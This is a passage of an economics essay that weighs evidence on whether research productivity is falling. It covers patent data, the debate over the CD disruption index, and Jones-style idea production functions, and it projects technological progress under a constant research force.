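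### Do markets hold good ideas back?

The essay in Asterisk blames the market. A country's productivity is the average of its firms' productivity, weighted by their size. If two firms of equal size have productivities of 100 and 200, the average is 150. If the more productive firm grows to three-quarters of the market, the average rises to 175, even though nobody has invented anything. If it shrinks to a quarter, the average falls to 125. Economists call an economy's ability to move business towards its more productive firms *allocative efficiency*.

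Asterisk cites a study by Decker and colleagues that found individual American firms have been improving as fast as before, while less productive firms have gained market share. It also cites Akcigit and Ates, who attribute most of the decline in business dynamism to lagging firms no longer catching up with leaders. Together with the patent data, these findings suggest that research is working about as well as ever but markets are failing to spread the results.

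This explanation fits some of what Fort and colleagues found. Patenting firms grew faster than other firms between 1987 and 2002, but the advantage then disappeared, and in the 2010s they grew more slowly. However, the essay drew on a 2025 draft, which estimated the link between a firm's patents and its growth only for publicly traded firms. The 2026 version covers all patenting firms, and in it the link does not weaken. The link probably would have weakened if markets had stopped rewarding inventive firms.

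Asterisk also relies on evidence from the stock market. Economists estimate what investors think a patent is worth from any jump in the owner's share price when the patent office grants it. In an April 2025 draft, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues estimated that a 1% increase in a firm's research spending raised the total value of its patents by 0.28% in the late 1970s, but had no effect by the 2010s. The value that extra research brought fell, but the part of patent value common to all firms rose, so Asterisk isn't quite right to describe the result as a fall in the value of the average patent.

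Investors may value new patents less because the market no longer lets good firms expand, or because the inventions are less useful. The measure also omits public benefits that the firm can't charge for, and it includes profit from patents used mainly to block competitors. Fort and colleagues left the measure out of the main results in the 2026 version of their paper.

Growth may have slowed across all firms for reasons that don't require a shortage of ideas, and the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests several. (Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works at the group.) Ideas may be spreading more slowly from the best firms to the rest. Established firms may use political connections to hold off competitors, although Goldschlag found in earlier work that federal regulation alone cannot explain the decline in dynamism. The workforce has also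 grown more slowly since the 1970s, which seems to have reduced the number of start-ups.

### What patents miss

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas even apart from the stock market evidence. Firms keep some inventions secret and file some patents mainly to obstruct rivals. Patent law and patent office practices also change over time. Fort and colleagues allow for changes that affect all firms alike, but a change that mattered more for software than for machinery could still distort their results. They also acknowledge that the ideas people patent may be getting easier to find while other, more important ideas are getting harder to find. Their panel leaves out universities and government laboratories, where much of the research into those other ideas presumably happens.

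The dates matter as well. Of the 41-fold decline that Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy, only a factor of 1.7 came between the 1980s and the 2000s, so most of it had already happened before the period that Fort and colleagues can say much about. Even if weaker markets explain everything that has gone wrong since 1980, they would explain only a small part of the total. (The decline in chip research overlaps much more with the patent data.)

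### Scoring disruption with citations

Citation records cover universities as well as firms, and those for papers go back to 1945. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They concluded that both had become much less "disruptive", meaning less likely to push a field in a new direction. The finding came up in congressional hearings and speeches by White House officials, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*.

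Park and his co-authors used a score called the CD index, which is short for consolidation–disruption. It rests on the assumption that if a discovery makes older work obsolete, later authors will cite the discovery and stop citing what came before. To score a paper, you look at everything published in the next five years and count three groups:

- F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list.
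- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those works.
- R is the number that cite at least one of those works but not the paper.

The score is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

It runs from −1, for a paper that purely consolidates earlier work, to 1, for one that completely displaces it.

Suppose four later papers cite yours. One cites none of the older work in your reference list, and the other three cite some of it. Your score is (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5. If four more papers cite the older work but not yours, the score moves towards zero, to (1 − 3)/8 = −0.25.

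Now suppose the database has lost your reference list. It no longer connects any later paper to the older work, so the last four papers drop out and the first four all count as citing yours alone. Your score becomes 4/4 = 1, the highest possible, although your research has not changed.

Science can be producing a lot even when its average disruption score is low. A paper that makes an existing vaccine safer could save many lives but would probably count as consolidating. The average also falls if the number of disruptive papers stays the same while the number of ordinary ones grows. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, this is roughly what the study found, with breakthroughs still happening but making up a shrinking share of the literature. If so, science isn't necessarily producing fewer breakthroughs overall.

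### Missing references

On 12 August 2026, *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues, with a reply from Park's team. Holst, Algaba and colleagues first made the case in a 2024 preprint, *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*.

They noticed that the 2023 study's histograms showed no papers or patents with a score of exactly 1, the highest possible. A bug in the plotting software had dropped them from the charts, but the averages still included them. The main database contained 972,161 such papers, or 4.3% of the total. These papers contribute about 0.043 to the overall average score, which Park's team puts at 0.040. They therefore account for roughly all of the average, and a modest change in their number could produce a large trend.

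The databases listed no references for most of these works. Holst and colleagues looked up the originals of random samples of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. These gaps were more common in older records, which made early work look more disruptive than later work. They concluded that the falling curves mostly reflect improvements in record-keeping. When they left out every work with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

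That last test is a little too harsh. A few works score 1 because they really displaced earlier work, and removing them would shrink the decline even if it were real. This probably makes little difference for papers, since 97% of those with a score of 1 in the critics' open database had no recorded references. It matters more for patents, where the figure was 78%.

### What survives the correction

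Park, Leahey and Funk reply to their critics in a 2025 preprint, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They ran the critics' own statistical model, which adjusts separately for works with no references, on the original data. The average disruptiveness score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They add that the critics' own tables contain significant declines that the critics never discuss.

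With more than 22 million papers, almost any difference will be statistically significant, so the size of the decline matters more. Park's team says that the decline of 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel prize, which scores 0.131. But it is also only 4% of the index's range, which runs from −1 to 1. Nearly all papers score close to zero, and even Nobel-winning work is not far from the average, so a small shift in scores can look large or negligible, depending on the comparison.

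In their reply, Park's team also disputes the critics' data. Holst and colleagues used SciSciNet, an open database, instead of Web of Science, the commercial database used in the 2023 study. Park's team found that 20% of the SciSciNet works they could match to other databases weren't research. These included millions of editorials, obituaries and letters, as well as *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back* and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Such works usually have no references, and their share of the sample fell from 40% in 1945 to 8% in 2010. That drop alone could make it look as if missing references were becoming rarer. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

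This is a good reason to distrust SciSciNet, but it does not fully answer the critique. The 972,161 papers with a perfect score were in Web of Science, and removing them eliminated most of the decline there. The critics say they reconstructed the original Web of Science analysis and that their conclusion holds. Funk told The Economist that they had done the reconstruction improperly. Because Web of Science is not openly available, outsiders can't easily check who is right.

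Both sides may be right about the numbers, at least in SciSciNet. The critics found no decline in average scores after removing papers without references. Park's team also removed such papers, but ranked the rest by score and found that the average paper fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Since most scores are bunched near zero, a tiny fall in score can drop a paper below many others. The typical paper may well have become slightly more consolidating without much change in the average score.

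The critique's published title is more cautious than the preprint's, and says that errors in the data "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis goes further in a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where the critique originated, saying that almost the entire decline disappears. He adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking, only that the 2023 study was not a reliable basis for saying it is becoming less so.

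Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that the index falls because of "citation inflation", a problem that would remain even if every record were perfect. As more work appears, there is more to cite. A paper with fifty references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them than a paper with ten, so B and R tend to rise even if the research is just as original. According to The Economist, their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may have increased between 2005 and 2015. Park's team replies that it adjusted for changing citation habits, and that nearly 100 studies have now found a decline, some of them without using citations at all.

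### The case of patents

The evidence for a large decline is weaker for patents than for papers, because the 2023 study left out all citations to patents from before 1976. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) gives the example of an American patent from 1980 that cites 13 earlier patents, all published between 1958 and 1974. The cutoff removes all 13 of these citations, but none of the 11 made by a patent from 2003, which are all to patents from 1976 or later.

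This matters most for patents granted soon after 1976 and makes them look far too disruptive. Macher and colleagues put the missing citations back and recalculated the averages:

| Average CD score of American patents | 1980 | 2010 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without citations to patents from before 1976 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| With all citations to earlier patents | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The missing citations account for 88% of the decline. As a further check, the analysis was repeated as if the records began in 1986 or 1996. Both times, the scores started high and fell steeply over the following years, as they had after 1976. The error was largest for mechanical inventions, which tend to cite old patents, and smallest for information technology.

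The reply to Holst and colleagues does not seem to solve this problem. Its model allows for patents with no recorded references, but it would treat a 1982 patent that had lost eight of its ten references as a normal record, so the patent would still look too disruptive. The decline of 0.155 that Park's team reports for patents is therefore probably too large. Macher and colleagues' figure of 0.04 seems closer to the truth.

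After including citations to patent applications, which the 2023 study had ignored, Macher and colleagues also found that the *number* of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, especially since 2008. This fits the rise in patents per research dollar that Fort and colleagues found, although neither result measures the value of each invention.

The large decline in patents was mostly an error, while a smaller decline in the disruptiveness of papers may be real. Neither trend is strong evidence about research productivity in the sense used in the previous section, because the CD index measures how later authors cite a work, not how much the work adds to technology. The citation evidence can neither confirm nor refute the decline that Bloom and colleagues found.

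### What could be repaired

If good ideas are failing to spread, governments can help, for example by making it harder for dominant firms to buy up or shut out competitors, or easier for new firms to enter a market. If ideas themselves are scarce, the only remedy is more research or better ways of doing it.

Making markets work better would raise productivity only up to a point. In the example of the two firms, moving all the business to the better one raises average productivity from 150 to 200, but any further rise requires a new idea. The gain could be large and could take decades to arrive, but it can't sustain growth for centuries. Some causes of weak markets may also be hard to fix. If slower growth in the workforce is one reason for the lack of start-ups, a shrinking population would probably make the shortage worse.

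The market explanation also affects what extra researchers could achieve. The Economic Innovation Group argues that even millions of brilliant AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom if firms are slow to adopt their ideas. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts of economic growth, but it matters less for whether science would stagnate, because an invention adds to a civilisation's technical knowledge even if nobody manages to sell it.

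The rise in patents per research dollar may be the most useful number here for judging whether science would stagnate. In the first section's example of a shrinking population, technology hit a ceiling even though each person kept finding as many ideas as ever. To avoid that ceiling, productivity per person would have to keep rising about as fast as the population fell. Between 1977–81 and 2012–16, patents per dollar rose by about 1.2% a year, slightly faster than the population shrinks in that example. There would be no ceiling if this trend continued forever, research spending fell no faster than the population, and every patent were worth as much as the last, but those are big assumptions to base on 35 years of patent counts.

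## How growth models tie progress to the number of researchers

To project how far a fixed number of scientists would get in the next thousand years, economists need more than measurements of past research. They use an *idea production function*, an equation that gives the growth rate of technology for any number of researchers and any existing level of technology. The choice of equation matters because two of the leading candidates lead to opposite conclusions about a world whose population has stopped growing.

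### Romer's equation

The simplest version comes from Paul Romer's 1990 model, and it is the one that Bloom and colleagues set out to test:

growth rate of technology = α × N

In one growth model, technology grows at the rate αN, where N is the number of researchers and α is a constant. Once technology has doubled, the same researchers add twice as much each year, because earlier discoveries help with the next one. If growth starts at 1% a year, a constant number of researchers therefore doubles technology about every 70 years indefinitely.

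Romer had no evidence that research works in exactly this way. In *Draft for comment*, an essay on the history of these models, Jason Crawford explains that Romer wanted to show why firms pay for research, and chose the equation partly because it kept the mathematics simple. Romer wrote that exponential growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and that only data could settle whether research opportunities were running out.

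Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the data contradicted this equation. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million by 1987. If growth were proportional to their number, it would have risen about fivefold, but it showed no such increase.

### Jones's equation

Jones kept Romer's framework but let past progress affect the growth rate:

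growth rate of technology = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 68% if λ is 3/4.

The exponent β (beta) measures how strongly past progress slows further proportional progress. If β is zero and λ is 1, the equation is Romer's. If β is 3, each doubling of technology divides the growth rate by 2³, the factor of eight in the first section.

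Multiplying both sides by A gives the amount that researchers add each year:

yearly addition = α × N^λ × A^(1−β)

If β is between 0 and 1, a constant number of researchers adds more each year than the year before, but not enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant. If β is exactly 1, they add the same amount every year, like the hypothetical constant population in the first section. If β is above 1, they add less each year.

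### Growth in the long run

Suppose the number of researchers grows by n per cent a year and technology by g per cent. N^λ then grows by about λn per cent a year, which speeds progress up, and A^β grows by about βg per cent, which slows it down. The growth rate of technology can stay constant only if these two cancel out:

λn = βg, so g = λn/β

An economy that starts off this path tends to return to it. If technology grows faster than λn/β, difficulty rises faster than research effort and growth slows. If it grows more slowly, research effort rises faster than difficulty and growth speeds up. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) calculates how long this takes for an economy growing at 2% a year with a long-run rate of 1%. Half the gap closes in about 14 years if β is 3, but takes about 200 years if β is 0.2.

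The share of people who work in research does not appear in the formula. If a government permanently doubled that share, growth would speed up for a while and then return to its old rate. With β at 3 and λ at 1, the level of technology would end up about 26% higher than without the policy. In Romer's equation, the same policy would permanently double the growth rate. Economists call models like Jones's *semi-endogenous* because research produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

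In these models, N is the number of researchers in all the countries whose ideas spread, which in the long run may mean the whole world. Ideas cross borders, so Luxembourg and Singapore do not depend on their own few researchers. The models therefore do not imply that countries with fast-growing populations should get richer faster.

Every theory of lasting exponential growth needs something that grows in proportion to its own size. In Romer's model this is technology, and in a model by Robert Lucas it is people's skills, as Jones (2022) notes in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides. Jones uses population instead, because people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers. This is a good reason to think population can grow exponentially, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

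### Estimating beta

Rearranging the long-run formula gives a rough way to estimate β:

β = λ × growth of research effort ÷ growth of technology

American research effort grew by 4.3% a year between the 1930s and the 2000s, and TFP grew by about 1.5%. If λ is 1, these rates give a β of 2.9. Growth also slowed over the period, which raises the estimate slightly. For computer chips, research effort grew by about 6.8% a year and the number of transistors per chip by 35%, so β is about 0.2. For corn and soybeans, Jones estimates β at 6 or 7.

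Chips have the lowest β, even though chip research needed 18 times as many people by the end, because β measures how much harder progress gets with each doubling, and transistor counts doubled more than twenty times. Each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. By contrast, corn yields doubled roughly once, while research on corn seed rose 23-fold. β also depends on what A counts, since a doubling of transistors is worth less than a doubling of harvests. For the economy as a whole, Jones deals with this by measuring technology in units that raise income one for one.

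Duplicated work could account for part of the measured decline, so Jones uses two pairs of estimates: β of about 3 with λ at 1, and β of about 2 with λ at 3/4. The ratio λ/β is 0.33 for the first pair and 0.38 for the second, so either way, long-run income per person grows at about a third of the rate of population growth. If population grew by 1% a year, income per person would double roughly every two centuries.

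### Why growth used to be faster

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, far above a third of the rate of population growth. Jones explains the difference by splitting the 2% into its sources:

| Source of growth in US income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More years of schooling | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 |
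| A rising share of people in research | 0.7 |
| A growing population | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Only the last of these can continue indefinitely, even in principle. Schooling rose by slightly under a year per decade during the twentieth century, from about 4 years to 13, and each extra year makes a worker perhaps 5–7% more productive. But lifespan limits how long people can stay in school, and in the United States the rise has already levelled off. Similarly, once employers have stopped turning away talented women, that change can produce no further growth.

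Better education could sustain exponential growth without extra researchers only if skills compounded from one generation to the next. Jones points out that a child whose parents know twice as much would then have to learn twice as much in every hour of school. If each year of education instead raises a researcher's productivity by a fixed percentage, twenty years of it make every generation of researchers more productive than untrained people by the same amount.

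The share of people in research can rise for longer, because fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people are full-time researchers. Jones's figures imply that the research share that the American economy draws on has grown by about 2% a year. At that rate, everyone on Earth would be a researcher in about 330 years. Growth in the research workforce has already slowed. In the United States, it fell from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% between 2003 and 2018. Across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, it fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. If China and Russia are included, the slowdown almost disappears, though much of China's research may so far have gone into catching up.

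Jones calls the split a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its weakest part is the estimates for population growth and the rising research share. Jones attributes one percentage point of growth to new ideas, assumes that income responds to research effort with an exponent of a third, and calculates how fast the research share must have risen to account for the rest of that point. With an exponent of a half, population growth and the rising research share would each account for 0.5 points, and long-run growth would be 0.5% a year instead of 0.3%. The broader conclusion is much safer because it depends only on the fact that no share can exceed 100%.

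Even growth of 0.3% a year depends on the population continuing to grow by 1% a year. If the population stops growing, the research force eventually stops growing too, and the formula gives a long-run growth rate of zero.

### What a constant research force would achieve

A growth rate that falls towards zero still leaves room for a lot of progress, depending on how slowly it falls. Set technology at 1 today and write g₀ for today's growth rate. With N constant, Jones's equation becomes

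dA/dt = g₀ × A^(1−β)

where dA/dt is the yearly addition. Solving it gives

A = (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

after t years. With β at 3 and growth starting at 1% a year, technology after 1,000 years is the cube root of 1 + 0.03 × 1,000, or 3.1 times today's level. The table compares this with other values of β.

| Technology with a constant research force (today = 1) | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After a million years |
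|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (Romer) | 22,000 | 3 × 10^43 | about 10^4343 |
| β = 1 | 11 | 101 | 10,001 |
| β = 2 | 4.6 | 14 | 141 |
| β = 3 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 31 |

If β is 3, technology would improve over the next thousand years by about the same factor as it did in the United States between the 1930s and the 2000s. By then, growth would have fallen to about 0.03% a year. Technology could still improve without limit, but further gains would take an extremely long time.

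When the number of researchers is constant, λ drops out of the calculation, so the two pairs of estimates that gave very similar results for a growing population give different ones. A constant population needs 33,000 years to reach ten times today's technology if β is 3, but only about 5,000 if β is 2. Historical data can't easily show which is right, because research effort has been growing for as long as anyone has measured it.

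The figures for the distant future are too uncertain to take literally, because the estimates of β come from a period in which American TFP rose less than threefold, and the table applies them to increases many times larger. The equation also assumes that progress has no ceiling, since A^(−β) keeps shrinking as A grows but never reaches zero. If the number of useful ideas were finite, progress would eventually fall below this curve.

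The result also depends on knowledge never becoming obsolete. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model in which a fixed fraction of knowledge becomes obsolete each period. Long-run growth again depends on population growth. With a constant population, knowledge eventually stops growing, as it does in the models that Alston and Pardey favour.

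Le Van and colleagues' model may not settle smoothly. If existing knowledge makes discovery hard enough, a society whose knowledge rises above its long-run path discovers too little to replace what it loses. Its knowledge then shrinks until discoveries become easy again, falling below the path. They chose the numbers that produce these cycles as a stress test rather than estimating them from data, so the cycles are a theoretical possibility and not a forecast.

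### Models in which new products absorb the researchers

Some economists accepted that Romer's equation did not fit the data but repaired it differently. Theirs are the models that led Bloom and colleagues to study individual products, in which new products absorb the extra researchers. The idea goes back to Alwyn Young, in *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998), and Peretto, Howitt and others developed it. With Q for the number of products, the equation is roughly

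growth rate of technology = α × (N/Q)^λ

If Q is proportional to the population, growth depends on the *share* of people who do research, not on their number.

In these models, often called Schumpeterian after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, a constant population with a constant research share therefore sustains exponential growth forever. This is the first row of the table above. Ha and Howitt (2006) state in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* that, under this theory, growth need not slow down whatever happens to world population growth.

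Jones (1998), in *Growth*, objects that the models need two quantities to take exact values. First, the number of products must grow exactly in proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, the number of researchers per product keeps rising and growth accelerates without limit. If it grows faster, research on each product falls towards zero. Second, β must be exactly zero within each product. If it is even slightly above zero, steady long-run growth depends on population growth again.

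Exact values are possible, since there might be some reason why twice as many people start twice as many product lines. But a small departure from them makes a huge difference over a long period. Even with β at 0.2, the low figure for computer chips, a constant number of researchers would multiply technology by 243 in a thousand years instead of by 22,000.

Jones's own model also depends on an exact condition, that population grows in proportion to its size. Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact which the model can take as given. That defence works for explaining the past, but it is less useful for forecasting a future in which population growth may stop.

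### Testing the rival models

Ha and Howitt make the strongest case for the product models. Between the early 1950s and 2000, the growth rate of the research workforce in the United States and other leading economies fell more than threefold, yet American TFP growth showed no clear trend. Under Jones's equation, technological progress should have slowed too. The product models require a roughly stable share of GDP spent on research for steady growth, and the American share stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% from 1957 to 2000. Jones's type of model also forecast less accurately, because it kept predicting a slowdown that had not happened.

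These results depend on the measure and the dates. Research spending was a fairly steady share of GDP, but researchers became a larger share of the workforce. Ha and Howitt acknowledge that leaving out defence and space research, which grew fastest in the late 1950s and the 1960s, would give the spending share a substantial upward trend as well. Their data end in 2000, before American productivity growth slowed from around 2003. They concede that long delays between research and growth could have hidden the pattern Jones expects. But if β is 3, half of any adjustment should take only a decade or two, which makes long delays a weak explanation.

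The case studies are strong evidence against the product models because they test the mechanism directly. If new products absorbed the extra researchers, the number working on each existing product should have stayed about the same. But research on corn seed and on chips rose about twentyfold without speeding up progress in either. In the 2017 draft of their paper, Bloom and colleagues also found research productivity falling in more than 85% of the firms they sampled. New products don't seem to have made up for this, since research productivity fell nationally too.

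Statistical tests of these models have given conflicting results. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 studies and found much support for the product models, but also at least one serious flaw in every study. Several, for example, used patents to count ideas. The stock of American patent applications grew by 2.8% a year between 1980 and 2014. If patents tracked knowledge, output per worker should have grown by about 4.3% a year, but it grew by 1.6%. Other studies compared series that were all trending upwards without checking whether the apparent links between them were real.

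In tests on the United States and 19 other OECD countries, Herzer tried to avoid these problems, and the results favoured Jones's type of model. *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models* (Kruse-Andersen, 2023), which used American data for 1953–2018, likewise found evidence against the idea that constant research effort produces constant exponential growth. It also found signs that researchers are "fishing out" the pool of ideas. An earlier working paper with the same title forecast that growth in American GDP per worker would settle between zero and 1.1% a year.

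The policy evidence is mixed. *R&D Policy and Schumpeterian Growth*, a study of American manufacturing, found that research tax credits had long-lasting effects on growth, as the product models predict, but direct subsidies had only temporary effects. Long-lasting effects aren't necessarily permanent, and Jones's equation allows effects that last for decades if β is low.

Jones's equation seems the better guide, mainly because of the case studies. Some studies Herzer reviewed support a mixture of the two theories, in which new products absorb part of the extra research and ideas also get harder to find. Long-run growth in such a mixture still depends on population growth, so it would still fade if the population stayed constant.

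### Do harder ideas imply stagnation?

Crawford argues that people draw too gloomy a conclusion from this. Ideas get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and growth depends on the balance between the two. Chip makers, for example, kept up a steady rate of progress by hiring more researchers. If only the difficulty of ideas mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had all the easy discoveries still ahead of them. In a later post, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* (2023), Crawford adds that growth has accelerated over the long run, and sees no reason for that to change.

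The first part of this argument is right, and Jones would agree with it. In the semi-endogenous model, technology grows exponentially for as long as the number of researchers does, however large β is. But it matters a great deal why people got better at finding ideas. In his lecture slides, Jones attributes the historical acceleration to population growth. For most of history, better farming fed more people, who had more ideas, which in turn fed still more people. Hunter-gatherers had easy discoveries ahead of them but very few people to make them. That history gives little reason to expect progress to keep accelerating once population stops growing.

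Crawford also points out that researchers benefit from technology such as spreadsheets, search engines, space telescopes and particle colliders. The estimates of β already include these benefits, however. American research productivity fell between the 1930s and the 2000s even though researchers gained computers. For a constant number of researchers to sustain exponential growth, new tools would have to offset rising difficulty much more than they did in the twentieth century.

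Crawford's best point may be that worse institutions or slow adoption of inventions could have caused part of the measured decline. If they did, the true β is lower than 3. With a β of 1, for example, a constant number of researchers would multiply technology by 11 in a thousand years instead of by 3, but growth would still fall from 1% a year to less than 0.1% over that time.

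## Why new ideas might become harder to find

The exponent β measures how fast research productivity has fallen, but not the cause. If researchers have used up the easy ideas, the decline is probably permanent. If laboratories have hired less able people or wasted the time of able ones, some of the decline could be reversed.

### Using up the easy ideas

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models growth as a search in which researchers draw new techniques at random from a fixed distribution. If a new technique beats the best existing one, its inventor gets a patent and it becomes the new standard; otherwise, it is useless.

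After K draws, the chance that the next one will be the best yet is about 1 in K, whatever the distribution. Jones compares this to weather records. If the climate isn't changing, every day on record is equally likely to be the hottest, so new records become rarer the longer people keep them. The first thousand draws produce about seven records, and the next 999,000 produce only about seven more.

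The value of those later records depends on how quickly techniques become rarer as they get better, which is determined by the upper tail of the distribution. The typical best of K draws is roughly the quality that one draw in K exceeds. With a Pareto tail, the chance of exceeding quality x is x^(−β), so the typical best is K^(1/β). If β is 3, techniques that are twice as good are eight times as rare. With an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), so the typical best is the natural logarithm of K. In the third row of the table, techniques are spread evenly between 0 and 10, so quality cannot exceed 10.

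| Quality of the typical best technique | 1,000 draws | 1 million draws | 1 billion draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto tail with exponent 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Exponential tail | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Evenly spread, with a limit of 10 | 9.99 | 9.99999 | 9.99999999 |

With the Pareto tail, each record is typically about 40% better than the last. With the exponential tail, each record is about one unit better, so the percentage improvement keeps shrinking.

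The Pareto case leads back to the equation in the previous section. If N researchers make N draws a year, the best technique grows at a rate of

(N/β) × A^(−β)

where A is its quality. This is Jones's equation with λ equal to 1, and its β is the exponent of the tail. A β of 3 could therefore simply mean that good techniques are rare in this particular way.

A constant number of researchers makes the same number of draws every year, so technology rises with the cube root of time if the tail is Pareto and with the logarithm of time if it is exponential. Growth slows in both cases, and is extremely slow in the second, but technology never hits a ceiling. For a constant number of draws to produce the steady exponential growth of Romer's equation, the tail would have to be so thick that the typical best of a thousand draws had more than 400 digits. Jones works out this case but doesn't think it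 realistic, partly because it would make firms far more unequal in size than they are.

Progress could stop at an upper limit without the kind of stagnation that worries Bostrom. If the limit comes from physical law, reaching it means reaching technological potential, and in the table researchers get within 0.1% of it after a thousand draws. A distant limit behind a thin tail would be worse, because researchers would remain far below their potential almost forever. If the exponential tail stopped at a quality of 100, for example, they would need something like 10^43 draws to get close.

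Market incentives could limit productivity much sooner. In a footnote to an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum notes that if the population stops growing, eventually nobody chooses to do research and productivity stops rising. Improvements keep getting harder to find while the number of customers stays the same, so looking for them becomes unprofitable. A government could remove this limit by paying for research itself.

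Kortum wanted to explain why the number of patents had stayed flat while the number of researchers rose sharply. In his model, steady growth in research produces a constant number of records a year, and with a Pareto tail these are enough to keep productivity growing steadily. The United States did grant its own inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But by 2019 the figure was 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. Jones points out that Kortum's model, taken literally, would then imply an eightfold rise in economic growth. Changes in patent law may explain some of the increase in patents, but breakthrough patents also rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century.

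The exponential tail does even worse on its own. American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, and TFP rose about 2.9-fold. If the total number of draws also rose 23-fold, an exponential tail would add only 3.1 units to the quality of the best technique. That would nearly triple its quality only if it started at about 1.6, the typical best of five draws, and people had surely tried more than five techniques by the 1930s.

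Both versions assume that the distribution never changes. Kortum suggests that successful research might also create general knowledge that improves the techniques not yet found, as the discovery of a new field presumably does. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in economics by sorting about 300,000 articles from 1950–2020 into 90 topics. They found that a typical topic grows, peaks and fades as a share of the field, while newer topics take its place. The total number of articles kept growing, by 3.2% a year.

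This supports the idea that people exhaust topics and then move on, but it doesn't show that moving on keeps research productivity constant. The number of authors grew by 4.7% a year, faster than the number of articles, so articles per author fell by almost two-thirds over seventy years. Aghion and colleagues attribute this to authors publishing more in journals outside the sample, which may be right. Articles are also a poor measure of discovery, since economists can write more articles that each contain less.

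### Recombining old ideas

In Kortum's model, researchers draw each technique independently, but most inventions reuse earlier ones. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares research to an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. Each successful new variety can then be used in further crosses.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs. If 1% of the pairs are good, researchers who test them all find 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried, which yield another 61. If 1% of the untried pairs are good each time, the next three rounds yield 109, 288 and 1,332 new ideas.

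Possible ideas don't run out in this example, but researchers have more pairs to test each round. The fifth round has 133,200 pairs, 27 times as many as the first. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn an abundance of potential ideas into usable ones. If a constant research force could test only 4,950 pairs a round, it would find 49 ideas every round. The number of ideas would keep rising without a ceiling, but its percentage growth would fall towards zero.

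In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones combines Weitzman's idea with Kortum's. A recipe either includes or leaves out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N possible recipes. Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make about a million. With an exponential tail, this doubling of ingredients also doubles the quality of the typical best recipe, from 6.9 to 13.9. More generally, the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, so technology grows as fast as the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated. Growth can therefore be exponential even if good techniques are very rare.

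Even with recombination, lasting exponential growth needs more and more researchers, which a population that has stopped growing cannot supply indefinitely. In the simplest version of the model, each researcher adds a fixed number of new ingredients a year, so with a constant research force, technology rises in a straight line, as it does when β is 1. This slowdown is still much gentler than it would be with independent draws from the same tail. The result also depends on the shape of the tail. With a bell curve, technology's growth rate is only half that of the number of ingredients. With some thinner tails, technology grows in a straight line even when the number of ingredients grows exponentially.

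Another weakness of Jones's model is that a researcher who adds the twenty-first ingredient must evaluate a million new recipes in the time it took to evaluate one for the first ingredient. Jones replies that people can dismiss most bad combinations at a glance, such as chicken ice cream, an example from the economist George Akerlof. Chess grandmasters likewise find good moves without examining every line of play. That's plausible for ice cream, but a drug that will fail in clinical trials may look excellent until then. Where testing is expensive, Weitzman's assumption seems better.

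Patent data give some support to the recombination explanation. By one count that Jones cites, new combinations of known technologies made up half of American patents in the 1800s and over three-quarters of recent ones. If the distribution of idea quality has a thin tail, the typical new idea is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth requires more and more ideas. That could explain why firms now get more patents for each research dollar even though research productivity has fallen. However, if patents now represented smaller steps, the link between growth in a firm's patent stock and the firm's own growth might have weakened, and Fort and her colleagues did not find that it had.

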